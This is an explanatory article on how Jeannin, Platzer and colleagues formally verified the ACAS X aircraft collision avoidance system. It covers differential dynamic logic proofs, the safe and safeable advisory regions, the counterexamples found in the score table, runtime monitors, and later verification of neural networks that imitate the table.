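# The formal verification of the ACAS X aircraft collision avoidance system, and what it shows about provably safe AI

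## What is ACAS X, and how can a proof cover aircraft in motion?

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of onboard computer systems that tell pilots how to change their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led its development as the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft have carried for decades. Between 2014 and 2017, while the design was still changing, a group around the computer scientists Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and André Platzer, then at Carnegie Mellon University, mathematically proved the conditions under which the system's instructions prevent a collision. They then compared those conditions with the instructions ACAS X actually gives. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with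 the risks of advanced AI, Platzer discussed such proofs as a way to get high assurance for autonomous systems. ACAS X is therefore a test case for the hope that engineers could prove an AI system safe before anyone has to rely on it.

### From TCAS to ACAS X

The FAA began work on TCAS in the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions. A TCAS computer sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate their distance and altitude. If an aircraft comes close, a recorded voice calls "traffic, traffic" and the crew looks out of the window. When a collision is about 15 to 35 seconds away, according to Aerospace America, the voice gives a maneuver alert and the cockpit display shows how fast to climb or descend. Such an instruction, for example "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not descend", is called an advisory. Neither TCAS nor the airliner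 version of ACAS X ever issues an advisory to turn.

TCAS has helped cut the risk of a mid-air collision by 90% since the US required it on airliners, according to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by The Air Current. But in 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after TCAS and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions.

Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the aircraft it might hit the intruder. They count a near mid-air collision (NMAC) as a failure even if the aircraft don't touch. An NMAC occurs when the two come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so the forbidden zone around the ownship is shaped like a hockey puck, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet thick.

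The main complaint about TCAS is its false alarms. James Kuchar, quoted in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), calls it "extremely successful but also very rigid", and adds that aircraft fly close together more often now than when engineers designed TCAS in the 1980s. ACAS X was meant to reduce both needless alerts and the risk of collision.

As of December 2026, airliners in the US and the EU may carry ACAS Xa, the version designed for them, but don't have to. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) lists it among four permitted systems, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) lets large aeroplanes carry either ACAS Xa or the latest TCAS. An article on the International Federation of Airworthiness website describes ACAS Xa as already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft.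 The U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would have the FAA write a rule requiring it on US airliners by the end of 2031. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) describes a compromise bill of 7 December that would direct the FAA to plan for advancing ACAS X. Neither bill is law yet.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

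The designers of TCAS started from the geometry of flight paths. ACAS X has a radically different design, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The design centers on a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. Such a model specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the points gained or lost along the way. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

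For ACAS X, a state describes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory at all. The probabilities are estimates of how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn. The penalty for an NMAC is a very large number of points. Alerts also carry a penalty of a few points, because they disrupt the crew and pilots would not accept a system that constantly interrupted them.

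Suppose, using invented numbers, that an NMAC carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If staying silent leaves a 1 in 500 chance of an NMAC, the expected penalty is 20 points. If a climb advisory cuts that chance to 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty is 2 points for the remaining risk plus 10 for the alert, or 12 in all, so the system issues the advisory. If the intruder is farther away and silence carries a risk of only 1 in 2,000, the expected penalty for silence is 5 points. Any alert would carry at least 10, so the system stays silent. Its designers intended it to accept a small risk of an NMAC in exchange for fewer alerts.

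Real encounters last many seconds and allow a new decision at each one, so the score of an action has to include everything that may follow. Dynamic programming computes this backward from the end of the encounter. In symbols, the score Q of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate gain or loss, P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Once the scores for later states are known, the scores for earlier ones can be calculated by averaging.

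The designers ran this computation in advance and stored the scores in a table. The version that Jeannin and colleagues examined in 2015 combines two sub-tables, one with 698,819 points and the other with 38,053,125. A real encounter almost never falls on a stored point, so the computer interpolates by taking a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding points, with more weight on the nearer ones. It then picks the advisory with the highest score. It sometimes corrects the result for factors that the Markov decision process left out, such as closeness to the ground or coordination with another aircraft carrying ACAS X.

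The resulting behavior comes from a table of numbers, not from written rules. An engineer who wants to know why "do not climb" ranks first at some point in the table will find only a higher number there. Those numbers are only as good as the estimated probabilities and chosen penalties used to compute them.

### Why simulation leaves gaps

Such a table can be tested in simulated encounters, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts the number for ACAS X in the millions. Those simulations cover only a small fraction of the encounters that could occur. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical encounter as having a horizontal distance of 0 to 7 nautical miles, a height difference of up to 4,000 feet either way, a relative horizontal speed of up to 1,000 knots, and a vertical speed for each aircraft of up to 5,000 feet per minute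 up or down. Trying 100 values of each of these five quantities would take 10 billion starting points. Even then, the sampled distances would be about 425 feet apart, not much less than the radius of the puck.

Each starting point then leads to many possible flights, because pilots respond early or late, gently or hard. With only three possible responses per second, there are about 3.5 billion different flights over 20 seconds from each start. Any grid, however fine, leaves the flights between its samples untested.

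Simulation can estimate how often NMACs occur in realistic traffic, with noisy sensors and intruders that turn. A safety proof of the kind discussed here doesn't give frequencies, but it can establish whether an NMAC is possible in any of the infinitely many flights that a given model allows. The proof has to assume a starting condition, because no system can prevent every NMAC. For example, every advisory fails if two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close to maneuver.

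### Hybrid systems and differential dynamic logic

A proof can cover many cases because it uses symbols in place of specific numbers. If an argument assumes only that a speed v is positive, it holds for every positive speed. A proof about ACAS X is harder because it has to handle two kinds of change. ACAS X acts in steps, since it can issue a new advisory every second, while the aircraft move continuously. Continuous motion is naturally described by a differential equation, which gives the rate at which each quantity changes. A system that combines both kinds of change is called a hybrid system.

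Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for describing hybrid systems, with rules for proving what they can and cannot do. Its programs look like small computer programs, except that physical motion is one of the instructions:

- **Assignment.** a := −b sets the acceleration a to −b. The variant a := ∗ sets it to any value whatever, which is how a model expresses that nobody knows what the pilot will do.
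- **Test.** ?P lets a run continue if condition P holds and discards the run otherwise.
- **Choice.** α ∪ β runs either program α or program β, and a proof has to cover both.
- **Repetition.** α* runs α any number of times, including zero.
- **Differential equation.** {x′ = v, v′ = a & Q} lets position x change at rate v and speed v change at rate a, for any length of time during which Q stays true.

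A semicolon between two programs means that the second runs after the first. The claims to prove have the form p → [α]q, which means that if p is true at the start, q is true after every possible run of α. Motion in dL may stop at any instant, so the claim also covers each moment along the way. A proof that no run ends in an NMAC therefore also rules out an NMAC partway through a run.

*Case Study*, a web page by Platzer's group, gives a short example from older work on roundabout maneuvers, in which two aircraft circle around each other. The claim is safeSeparation(x, y) → [trm] safeSeparation(x, y), where trm is the program for the maneuver. The formula means that aircraft that start safely apart stay safely apart throughout. The group's verification tool had earlier found a collision in a more classical roundabout.

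Because a failed test discards the run, a program whose tests can never pass has no runs, and any claim about all its runs is true simply because no run exists to contradict it. A careless modeler could therefore "prove" a controller safe by describing one that gets stuck. Jeannin and colleagues guard against this by always giving their model of ACAS X the option of keeping its current advisory, for which the test always passes.

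### A small proof about a braking car

A car makes the method visible without the geometry of flight. It is at position x, moving at speed v toward a stop line at position m, and its brakes slow it at a constant rate b. The claim is that it stops in time if v² ≤ 2b(m − x). In dL, with ∧ for "and":

b > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [{x′ = v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0}] x ≤ m

The condition v ≥ 0 inside the braces ends the motion when the car stops. Without it, the equation would make the car reverse.

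The proof uses the quantity v² + 2bx, which stays constant while the car brakes. Its first term, v², changes at the rate 2v · v′ = −2bv, and its second term, 2bx, changes at the rate 2b · x′ = 2bv, so the two changes cancel. The starting condition, rearranged, is v² + 2bx ≤ 2bm, so this inequality holds throughout the braking. Since v² is never negative, 2bx ≤ 2bm, and dividing by 2b gives x ≤ m.

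At 20 m/s, braking at b = 5 m/s², the car needs 400 / 10 = 40 meters to stop. After two seconds it has slowed to 10 m/s and covered 30 meters, and it needs exactly the remaining 10 meters to stop.

The condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) is an invariant, meaning that once it is true, it stays true whatever the program does. The goal itself, x ≤ m, is not an invariant, because a car one meter before the line at 20 m/s satisfies it but crosses the line a twentieth of a second later. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition, and finding the right one is usually the hard part. Checking it is easier, because the check involves only rates of change and doesn't require solving the equation of motion.

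Invariants also deal with software that keeps making decisions. Give the car a controller that acts at least once every ε seconds and may either brake or accelerate at rate A. Before it accelerates, it has to pass a test:

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

This leaves room for one full period of acceleration followed by braking from the higher speed. With A = 2 m/s² and ε = 1 second, a car at 20 m/s needs 69.4 meters of clear road before it may speed up, because it covers 21 meters in that second, reaches 22 m/s, and then needs 48.4 meters to stop. The proof shows that the invariant is true at the start, that each round of the loop preserves it whichever option the controller takes, and that it implies x ≤ m. Therefore x ≤ m holds however many decisions the controller makes, and the controller can choose freely as long as it respects the test. The ACAS X model has the same structure, with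 advisories in place of the accelerator and brake.

### What KeYmaera X takes on trust

The car proof fits on a page, and a reader can check it by hand. Proofs about aircraft have many more cases, and people make mistakes in them, so Platzer's group uses theorem provers, which are programs that accept a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. The 2015 ACAS X paper used KeYmaera, the first prover for dL, and the 2016 paper used its successor, KeYmaera X.

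A prover is software, and a bug in the wrong place could let it accept a false theorem. In KeYmaera, the code that had to be correct ran to about 66,000 lines. KeYmaera X cuts this to a core of about 2,000. *Research Interests of André Platzer* describes that core as a list of some 50 axioms and a single rule, uniform substitution, for replacing the symbols in an axiom with concrete formulas and programs. The rest of the program searches for proofs. A mistake there may waste time or miss a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because every proof step must pass through the core.

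The rules of dL reduce a proof about programs and motion to arithmetic over the real numbers, such as the last step of the car proof, from v² + 2bx ≤ 2bm to x ≤ m. Algorithms can decide any such question about polynomials, though the hard ones can take impractically long. KeYmaera X passes these questions to an outside solver and accepts the answer, so a user has to trust that solver as well as the core's 2,000 lines.

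Neither program can check whether the model matches the real world. Whoever wrote the formula chose the value b = 5 m/s². If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 meters to stop. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't cover a driver who left only 40 meters on that road.

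## What exactly did Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues prove?

For each advisory, Jeannin, Platzer and their colleagues identified a set of positions and speeds from which they proved that any pilot who follows it will avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC), provided the aircraft behave as their model assumes. They did not prove that ACAS X is safe, which also depends on whether it gives suitable advisories. They examined that separately, after finishing the proofs.

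Jeannin and colleagues made this split because they considered a direct proof about the score table intractable. The table's points divide the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions, each with its own interpolation. A proof about the aircraft needs only the equations of motion and a rule for what counts as following an advisory. It yields a formula that is true of a state and an advisory only if the advisory is safe in that state.

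Leaving the table out also kept the proof valid as the designers repeatedly revised the table. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou had earlier analyzed a Markov decision process based on the one behind ACAS X, and Jeannin and colleagues point out that someone would have to redo that analysis in full for each new version. The earlier analysis also adopted many of the designers' assumptions, such as dividing continuous motion into steps, along with any errors those assumptions cause.

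The work first appeared as a Carnegie Mellon technical report in 2014, followed by two conference papers in 2015. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, gave the main theorems. The other paper summarized them and greatly expanded the comparison with the table. The journal version, published online in October 2016 and in print in 2017, added a treatment of advisories that ACAS X later corrects.

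### Theorem 1, line by line

The central result is a single dL formula. With some symbols renamed for readability, it is:

```
1  R ≥ 0 ∧ H > 0 ∧ s ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 ∧
2  (w = −1 ∨ w = 1) ∧ Safe(r, h, v, w, u) →
3  [( ( ?true ∪
4       (w := −1 ∪ w := 1); u := ∗;
5       ?Safe(r, h, v, w, u); advisory := (w, u) );
6     a := ∗;
7     {r′ = −s, h′ = −v, v′ = a & wv ≥ wu ∨ wa ≥ A}
8  )∗] (|r| > R ∨ |h| > H)
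```

Three quantities change during the encounter: the horizontal distance r between the aircraft, the height h of the intruder above the ownship, and the ownship's climb rate v relative to the intruder. An advisory is written as a pair (w, u), where u is a vertical speed and w is +1 if the pilot must stay at or above that speed and −1 if the pilot must stay at or below it. Against a level intruder, "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" is (+1, 1,500) and "do not climb" is (−1, 0).

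Lines 1 and 2 set the starting conditions, where ∨ means "or". R is the radius of the puck, 500 feet, and H is its half-height, 100 feet. The aircraft close horizontally at speed s. A is the smallest vertical acceleration that counts as following the advisory. For most advisories it is g/4, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. The last condition, Safe(r, h, v, w, u), requires the encounter to begin in the safe region of some advisory.

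Lines 3 to 5 describe ACAS X, which can keep its current advisory or pick any new one that passes the Safe test. These lines don't specify how it picks, so the theorem applies to any system that issues only advisories that pass.

In line 6 the pilot chooses any vertical acceleration. Line 7 then moves the aircraft, and the condition after the & discards flights in which the pilot doesn't comply. To comply, the ownship must either have already reached the advised speed (wv ≥ wu) or be accelerating toward it at A or more (wa ≥ A). Multiplying by w reverses the inequalities for an upper limit, so "do not climb" becomes v ≤ 0.

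The star in line 8 repeats everything any number of times, which allows new advisories and lets the pilot vary the acceleration. The final condition is that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs.

The square brackets refer to every run, so the theorem covers every pilot who complies, whether they pull up at exactly g/4 or twice as hard, and whether they settle at 1,500 feet per minute or go on to 3,000. The safe region has the same role as the stopping condition for the braking car. An ownship that starts inside the region and follows the advisory stays inside it.

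### The slowest climb that still complies

Jeannin and colleagues found the safe region of a climb advisory by considering the slowest climb that complies with it. On this climb, the pilot accelerates upward at exactly A until reaching the advised speed u, then holds that speed. Every other compliant flight stays at or above this path, so if the puck passes over an intruder on the slowest climb, it does so on all of them.

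After t seconds, the slowest climb has raised the ownship by a height n(t):

n(t) = vt + At²/2, while t < (u − v)/A

n(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2A), from then on

The path is a parabola followed by a straight line. The term subtracted in the second formula is the height the ownship loses by not climbing at speed u from the start.

Seen from the intruder, the ownship also moves forward by st in that time. The advisory is safe if, at every time t from 0 onward,

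|r − st| > R or h < n(t) − H

In other words, the intruder is always either off to the side of the puck or below it. There is no allowance for an intruder above, because a pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more may climb much faster and hit it. For advisories that set an upper limit, such as "do not climb", the intruder is always either off to the side or above.

This is the implicit form of the safe region. It suits a proof, because it follows the motion directly, but nobody can check it by plugging in numbers, since it refers to infinitely many times t. The explicit form removes t by tracing the region's edge. If the ownship is descending when the climb advisory arrives, the puck's bottom left corner draws the edge on the way down, its bottom side draws the lowest stretch, and its bottom right corner draws the rest. Along the final straight climb, the condition is

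h < (u/s)(r − R) − (u − v)²/(2A) − H

The full explicit form has six pieces of this kind, and a computer can evaluate them almost instantly.

The group first tried to prove safety from the explicit form alone, which was much harder than the approach they settled on. They then proved the implicit form safe and, separately, proved the two forms equivalent. In theory, an algorithm could have derived one form from the other, but not in a reasonable time. Even with the proof split this way, most of the effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables until the outside solver could handle it.

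### A worked example

To apply these formulas to an example that is not in the papers, suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height and close head-on at 800 ft/s (about 474 knots). The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 ft/s), and the pilot responds at once with the minimum acceleration of g/4 (8.04 ft/s²).

The ownship reaches 25 ft/s after 3.1 seconds, having risen 39 feet. It covers the remaining 61 feet in another 2.4 seconds, so it needs about 5.6 seconds to rise 100 feet. In that time the two aircraft get about 4,440 feet closer. The puck has a 500-foot radius, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft start more than about 4,940 feet apart.

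The analysis of head-on encounters also covers other encounters in which neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed. Seen from above, the intruder then follows a straight line relative to the ownship. If that line misses the ownship by more than 500 feet, no NMAC can occur. If it misses by less, say 300 feet, it crosses the puck along a chord, and Pythagoras gives half the chord's length as √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet. The encounter is then equivalent to a head-on one with a puck radius of 400 feet. The group proved this reduction from three dimensions to two in KeYmaera, which left the other proofs with fewer variables.

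### Slow pilots and later advisories

The ACAS X specification allows pilots up to 5 seconds to react, or 3 if the advisory strengthens an earlier one. In the example, 5 seconds of level flight use up another 4,000 feet, so the climb would be safe beyond about 8,940 feet.

Theorem 2, the delayed version that the group proved, is much stricter. It allows for a pilot who accelerates the wrong way during the delay, at up to g/3 in Jeannin and colleagues' 2015 overview. In the example, the ownship would drop 134 feet in the five-second delay and end it descending at 54 ft/s. Recovering at g/4 to a climb of 25 ft/s would take almost 10 more seconds and leave it 274 feet below the intruder. It would need another 15 seconds to get 100 feet above. The advisory is therefore provably safe only if the aircraft are more than about 24,300 feet (4 nautical miles) apart, which is 30 seconds before they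 would meet. Most of that distance is needed because the pilot might descend after being told to climb.

Accounting for the pilot's delay also shows when ACAS X can safely give no advisory. The system can issue a new advisory every second, so giving none is safe if some advisory would still be safe after that delay plus one second.

ACAS X's designers told the group that these conditions were too restrictive. The system often starts with no advisory or a mild one, such as "do not climb", and issues a stronger one only if the danger grows. The first advisory would not be safe if the pilot followed it forever, but the designers don't intend pilots to do that.

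The journal version therefore adds safeable regions, from which a later advisory can still prevent an NMAC. Constructing them requires a limit on how hard the pilot may overdo the first advisory, typically an acceleration of g/2 and a vertical speed of 10,000 feet per minute. Otherwise nobody could say where the ownship will be when the next advisory takes effect. For a first advisory to climb, the calculation then looks at the lowest and highest places the ownship could have reached by that moment:

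- If the strongest climb advisory would carry it over the intruder even from the lowest place, the first advisory is safeable.
- It is also safeable if the strongest descend advisory would carry it under the intruder even from the highest place.

In both cases, there must also be no NMAC before the second advisory. Jeannin and colleagues proved in Theorem 5 that a system whose advisories all meet this condition never causes an NMAC in the model. They did not prove that the system can always find another safeable advisory when it needs one. If it can't, the model gets stuck, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens next.

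### What the model assumes

All of these theorems rest on the same simplified picture of an encounter:

- The system knows the exact positions and velocities of both aircraft, with no sensor noise.
- The pilot starts to comply within the stated delay, accelerates at least as hard as the specification requires, and goes on complying until the next advisory.
- There is only one intruder. It may be climbing or descending, but it flies in a straight line at constant velocity.
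- The ownship does not turn or change its horizontal speed.

The third assumption excludes an intruder that carries its own collision avoidance system, since its pilot would respond with a maneuver. Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line model by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle that case. This is a reasonable minimum standard, but the theorem does not cover intruders that maneuver. In the worked example, if the intruder begins the same climb at the same moment as the ownship, the two aircraft stay at the same altitude until they collide.

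### Letting the intruder maneuver

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the assumption about the intruder. They modeled the encounter as a two-player game in differential game logic, an extension of dL, and proved that the ownship has a winning strategy, a rule for choosing its acceleration that avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does.

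In the game, the ownship's opponent picks the advisory from all those that pass the safe-region test, so the proof has to work for every one of them. The ownship then picks its acceleration. The intruder picks its acceleration afterwards and may change it any number of times before the ownship can respond. This reflects a real limitation of ACAS X, which tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

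If the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to c, the winning strategy for a climb advisory is to accelerate upward at A + c until the ownship is climbing at the advised speed relative to the intruder, and at c after that. Even if the intruder pulls up as hard as it can, the ownship's initial upward acceleration relative to it is at least A. The relative motion is then no worse than against an intruder flying straight, so the old safe region still holds. The strategy requires a more agile ownship, which must be able to accelerate at g/2 if the intruder can accelerate at g/4. The model limits accelerations but not climb rates, so in a long encounter the strategy could require a climb that no airliner can sustain.

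In a separate model, the intruder can vary the horizontal closing speed between zero and a fixed maximum by turning or changing speed, but it cannot turn back to chase the ownship. With a maximum of 800 ft/s, the safe distance in the worked example stays at about 4,940 feet, because a slower approach only gives the ownship more time to climb.

These results are weaker than Theorem 1 in that the game proofs show only that some response works, while Theorem 1 covers every response that complies with the advisory. A pilot who follows the advisory but not the winning strategy may still have an NMAC. The games also leave out the reaction delay, so the ownship responds as soon as the advisory arrives.

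In the preprint of the same paper, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) extended the proof for vertical maneuvers to safeable advisories but left horizontal maneuvers for future work. KeYmaera X took 18 seconds to check the simplest of their proofs and about 23 minutes to check the one for safeable advisories. They still had to assume a single intruder that is less maneuverable than the ownship, a known limit on what the intruder can do, exact knowledge of positions and velocities, and an ownship that doesn't turn. Any proof needs some limit on the intruder, because an aircraft that can outmaneuver the ownship can always force a collision.

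### Safe advisories that fail the test

The conditions are sufficient for safety, but Jeannin and colleagues did not prove that they are necessary. An advisory that fails them may still be safe, and some certainly are. Suppose the intruder is more than 100 feet above the ownship, exactly 500 feet away horizontally, and moving away. The ownship would need infinite upward acceleration to cause an NMAC. A climb advisory still fails the condition, which makes no exception for an intruder directly over the edge of the puck.

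The safeable condition is too strict for a more practical reason. It requires one follow-up advisory, fixed at the start, that will work however the pilot responds to the first. ACAS X chooses its follow-up later, based on what the pilot has done. It can order a climb if the ownship is already high and a descent if it is low, so it can keep the aircraft safely apart in some encounters where neither order would have worked for every possible response.

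## Is the real ACAS X, or a neural network in its place, proved safe?

Neither the real ACAS X nor a neural network in its place has been proved safe in all encounters. The theorems cover any system that issues only advisories from the proved regions, but ACAS X sometimes issues advisories outside them. Jeannin and colleagues showed this by checking the score table of a 2015 development version, "run 13", against their conditions. In billions of states, the table's advisory failed the proved condition although another advisory met it. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate such tables, and have proved some of these networks safe in restricted encounters and found unsafe advice in others.

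### The check of 648 billion states

A state in the table combines seven quantities: the relative height of the intruder, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the horizontal distance, the size and angle of the relative horizontal velocity, and the previous advisory. The designers gave each quantity between 25 and 187 values, with closer spacing where the danger is greater. Heights go up in steps of 50 feet near the ownship, but the last step is 4,000 feet. These values combine to make 648,591,384,375 states.

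Checking each state against the explicit form of the safe region takes only simple arithmetic. Even so, the check in the journal version took about eight days on ten machines with 48 cores each.

In a given state, the table's advisory may meet the proved condition. If it doesn't but another available advisory does, the state is a counterexample. If no available advisory meets the condition, the state is unresolvable.

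In their 2015 overview, Jeannin and colleagues reported that 2.3% of the states, about 15.2 billion, were counterexamples when the pilot takes 3 seconds to respond. They classed the other 97.7% as "safe or unresolvable". That group includes every state in which all the available advisories fail, so 97.7% is not the share proved safe.

The journal version gives separate figures for unresolvable states, and adds a check of the safeable condition, which allows for a later correction:

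| Condition checked | States covered | Counterexamples | Unresolvable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, 2015 overview, 3-second delay | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) | no separate figure |
| Safe, journal version | about 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion (about 8%) | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| Safeable, journal version | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million (at most 0.14%) | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

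The middle row covers only states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" (no action necessary). With a 3-second delay, during which the pilot may accelerate at up to g/3, it has 14.95 billion counterexamples and 11.59 billion unresolvable states. The table's advisory met the condition in the remaining states, roughly 170 billion or 86%.

The ranges come from 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot. Both the lowest and the highest safeable counts are for the slowest pilot, who follows the first advisory after 5 seconds and the second after 7. The count is 32 million if that pilot hardly accelerates during the delay and 899 million if the acceleration can reach g/2. A lower count isn't always an improvement, because some states stop being counterexamples only because no advisory works any more. For the steadiest pilot, a 1-second delay cuts the safeable counterexamples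 from 266 million to 100 million but raises the number of unresolvable states by about 240 million.

These percentages don't measure collision risk, because the grid gives rare states the same weight as common ones. For example, in one published counterexample, the ownship climbs at 10,000 feet per minute while the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,390 knots.

### What the check left out

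The check covered only the grid states, and interpolation between them can give the top score to an advisory that ranks first at none of the surrounding states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "climb" scores 10 at one state, "descend" scores 0 and "do not climb" scores 6. At the neighboring state, "climb" scores 0, "descend" scores 10 and "do not climb" still scores 6. Halfway between them, "climb" and "descend" both average 5, so "do not climb" ranks first with 6, a result that checking the two grid states would not have tested.

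Jeannin and colleagues also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight. Including them would have made the calculation several orders of magnitude larger. As in the proofs, they assumed perfect sensors. For these reasons, they describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification, and even a count of zero would not have proved the whole system safe.

Run 13 was also a development version, so its counts don't apply to the ACAS Xa that airliners may now carry. Anyone with a later table could repeat the check using the same formulas.

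### A "do not climb" advisory that causes an NMAC

In one counterexample from the journal version, obeying the advisory causes the NMAC. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet above, and the aircraft close head-on at 200 ft/s. The ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute (33 ft/s) and the intruder is descending at 1,500 (25 ft/s). They will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally between 17.5 and 22.5 seconds from now, so an NMAC is possible only then.

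If both aircraft carry on as they are, the height difference shrinks by 58 feet every second. They pass through the same altitude after 10.3 seconds, while still more than 1,900 feet apart. By 17.5 seconds the intruder is 415 feet below the ownship, and there is no NMAC.

The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who responds at once with an acceleration of g/4 levels off in 4.1 seconds, after rising another 68 feet. The intruder keeps descending, so after t seconds its height above the ownship is

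600 − 68 − 25t feet

At 17.5 seconds this is about 95 feet, just inside the 100-foot limit, and at 20 seconds it is 32 feet. An advisory to maintain the climb would have kept the aircraft well apart.

The NMAC happens only if ACAS X does not strengthen or reverse its advice in time. In tests based on counterexamples to the safe condition, the full system issued later advisories that resolved many of the encounters.

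The ACAS X team had independently found this fault through simulation and was correcting it in a later revision. But a similar counterexample in the 2015 overview did lead to a design change. The intruder is 1,200 feet above, the aircraft close at 180 ft/s, and "do not climb" again turns a safe crossing into an NMAC. An inspection of the table traced the fault largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers began to improve. This is decent evidence that the check was useful to the engineers, but it doesn't show that the check made ACAS X safe.

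Safeable counterexamples are more worrying, because a later advisory may come too late. In one, the intruder is 1,500 feet away and 300 feet above the ownship. The ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the intruder at 3,000. They are closing at only 90 feet per second, on slightly offset paths. In 12.6 seconds they will come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and they will stay that close for 7 seconds.

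The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. If a second advisory takes effect after 7 seconds, neither of the extreme options works:

- The strongest descent advisory is 2,500 feet per minute, still slower than the intruder. The height difference falls below 100 feet after about 16.6 seconds.
- The strongest climb advisory takes the ownship up past the intruder, but it is only about 77 feet above when the 7 seconds begin.

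An initial advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute would have worked even with a 5-second delay. By the same arithmetic, the ownship would be about 140 feet above the intruder at that point.

### Proposed repairs and the runtime monitor

Jeannin and colleagues suggested three ways to build the proved conditions into ACAS X:

- **Change the optimization.** The Markov decision process would carry a prohibitive penalty for advisories outside the safe region. This corrects the table at its source, but someone has to choose the penalty, and the new table would still need checking between grid states.
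- **Add a runtime monitor.** A separate program would check each final advisory against the safe region and replace it if necessary. This gives the strongest guarantee, at the price of another decision-making component on the aircraft.
- **Add an in-flight score.** ACAS X already adjusts its scores during flight, so a further adjustment against unproved advisories would fit the existing design. Its size, and its interaction with the other adjustments, would need more study.

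In 2015 the group was discussing all three with the development team. Neither the 2015 overview nor the journal version reports that the team adopted any of them.

The monitor proposal draws on ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and Platzer for deriving a monitor from a model in dL. The model describes a control envelope, the set of actions proved safe in each state. ModelPlex turns the model into a formula that relates the current state to the proposed action. The braking car, for example, needed 69.4 meters of clear road before it could speed up from 20 m/s. If its controller tries to accelerate with 60 meters left, the formula is false and the monitor brakes instead. This works with any controller, including a program that nobody understands.

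For ACAS X, the envelope is the set of advisories that pass the proved condition. A monitor could correct the counterexamples, but in the unresolvable states it would have no proved replacement. If it enforced the strict safe condition, it would overrule many of the mild early advisories that the designers want, and pilots would get more disruptive alerts. Enforcing the safeable condition would interfere far less.

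### Neural networks that imitate the table

The score tables are large and certified aircraft computers have little memory, but a neural network can approximate a table in far less space. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, worked with VerticalCAS, an open-source system that they modeled on early versions of ACAS Xa because the real one was not fully public. They trained nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with 125 hidden neurons. The networks cut the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Because their advice differed in the remaining cases, evidence about the table's safety doesn't carry over to the networks.

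To prove the networks safe, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters with a level-flying intruder into 653,600 small cells and used a verification tool to find which advisories a network could give in each cell. They then assumed that the network could give any of those advisories at any point in the cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. Repeating this step gives a set that contains every cell the aircraft could reach and may include some it could not. If the set never includes an NMAC, the networks cannot lead to one within the model. The set stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation, with no NMAC in it, so the result holds for all later times.

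The proof depends on assumptions about how the pilot flies. With a climb advisory, it allows any acceleration between 7.2 and 17.2 ft/s² until the ownship reaches the advised speed, and none after that. When this band was widened by another 1 ft/s² on each side, the analysis could no longer rule out a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The proof also failed with a 3-second pilot delay, because the networks could keep reversing their advice while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

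The proof for a companion system that advises turns had a smaller margin for error, and held only if both aircraft kept almost exactly to the assumed turn rates. For networks trained with a lower penalty for alerts, the proof held with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but those networks alerted more often. The proof failed with position errors of up to 5%.

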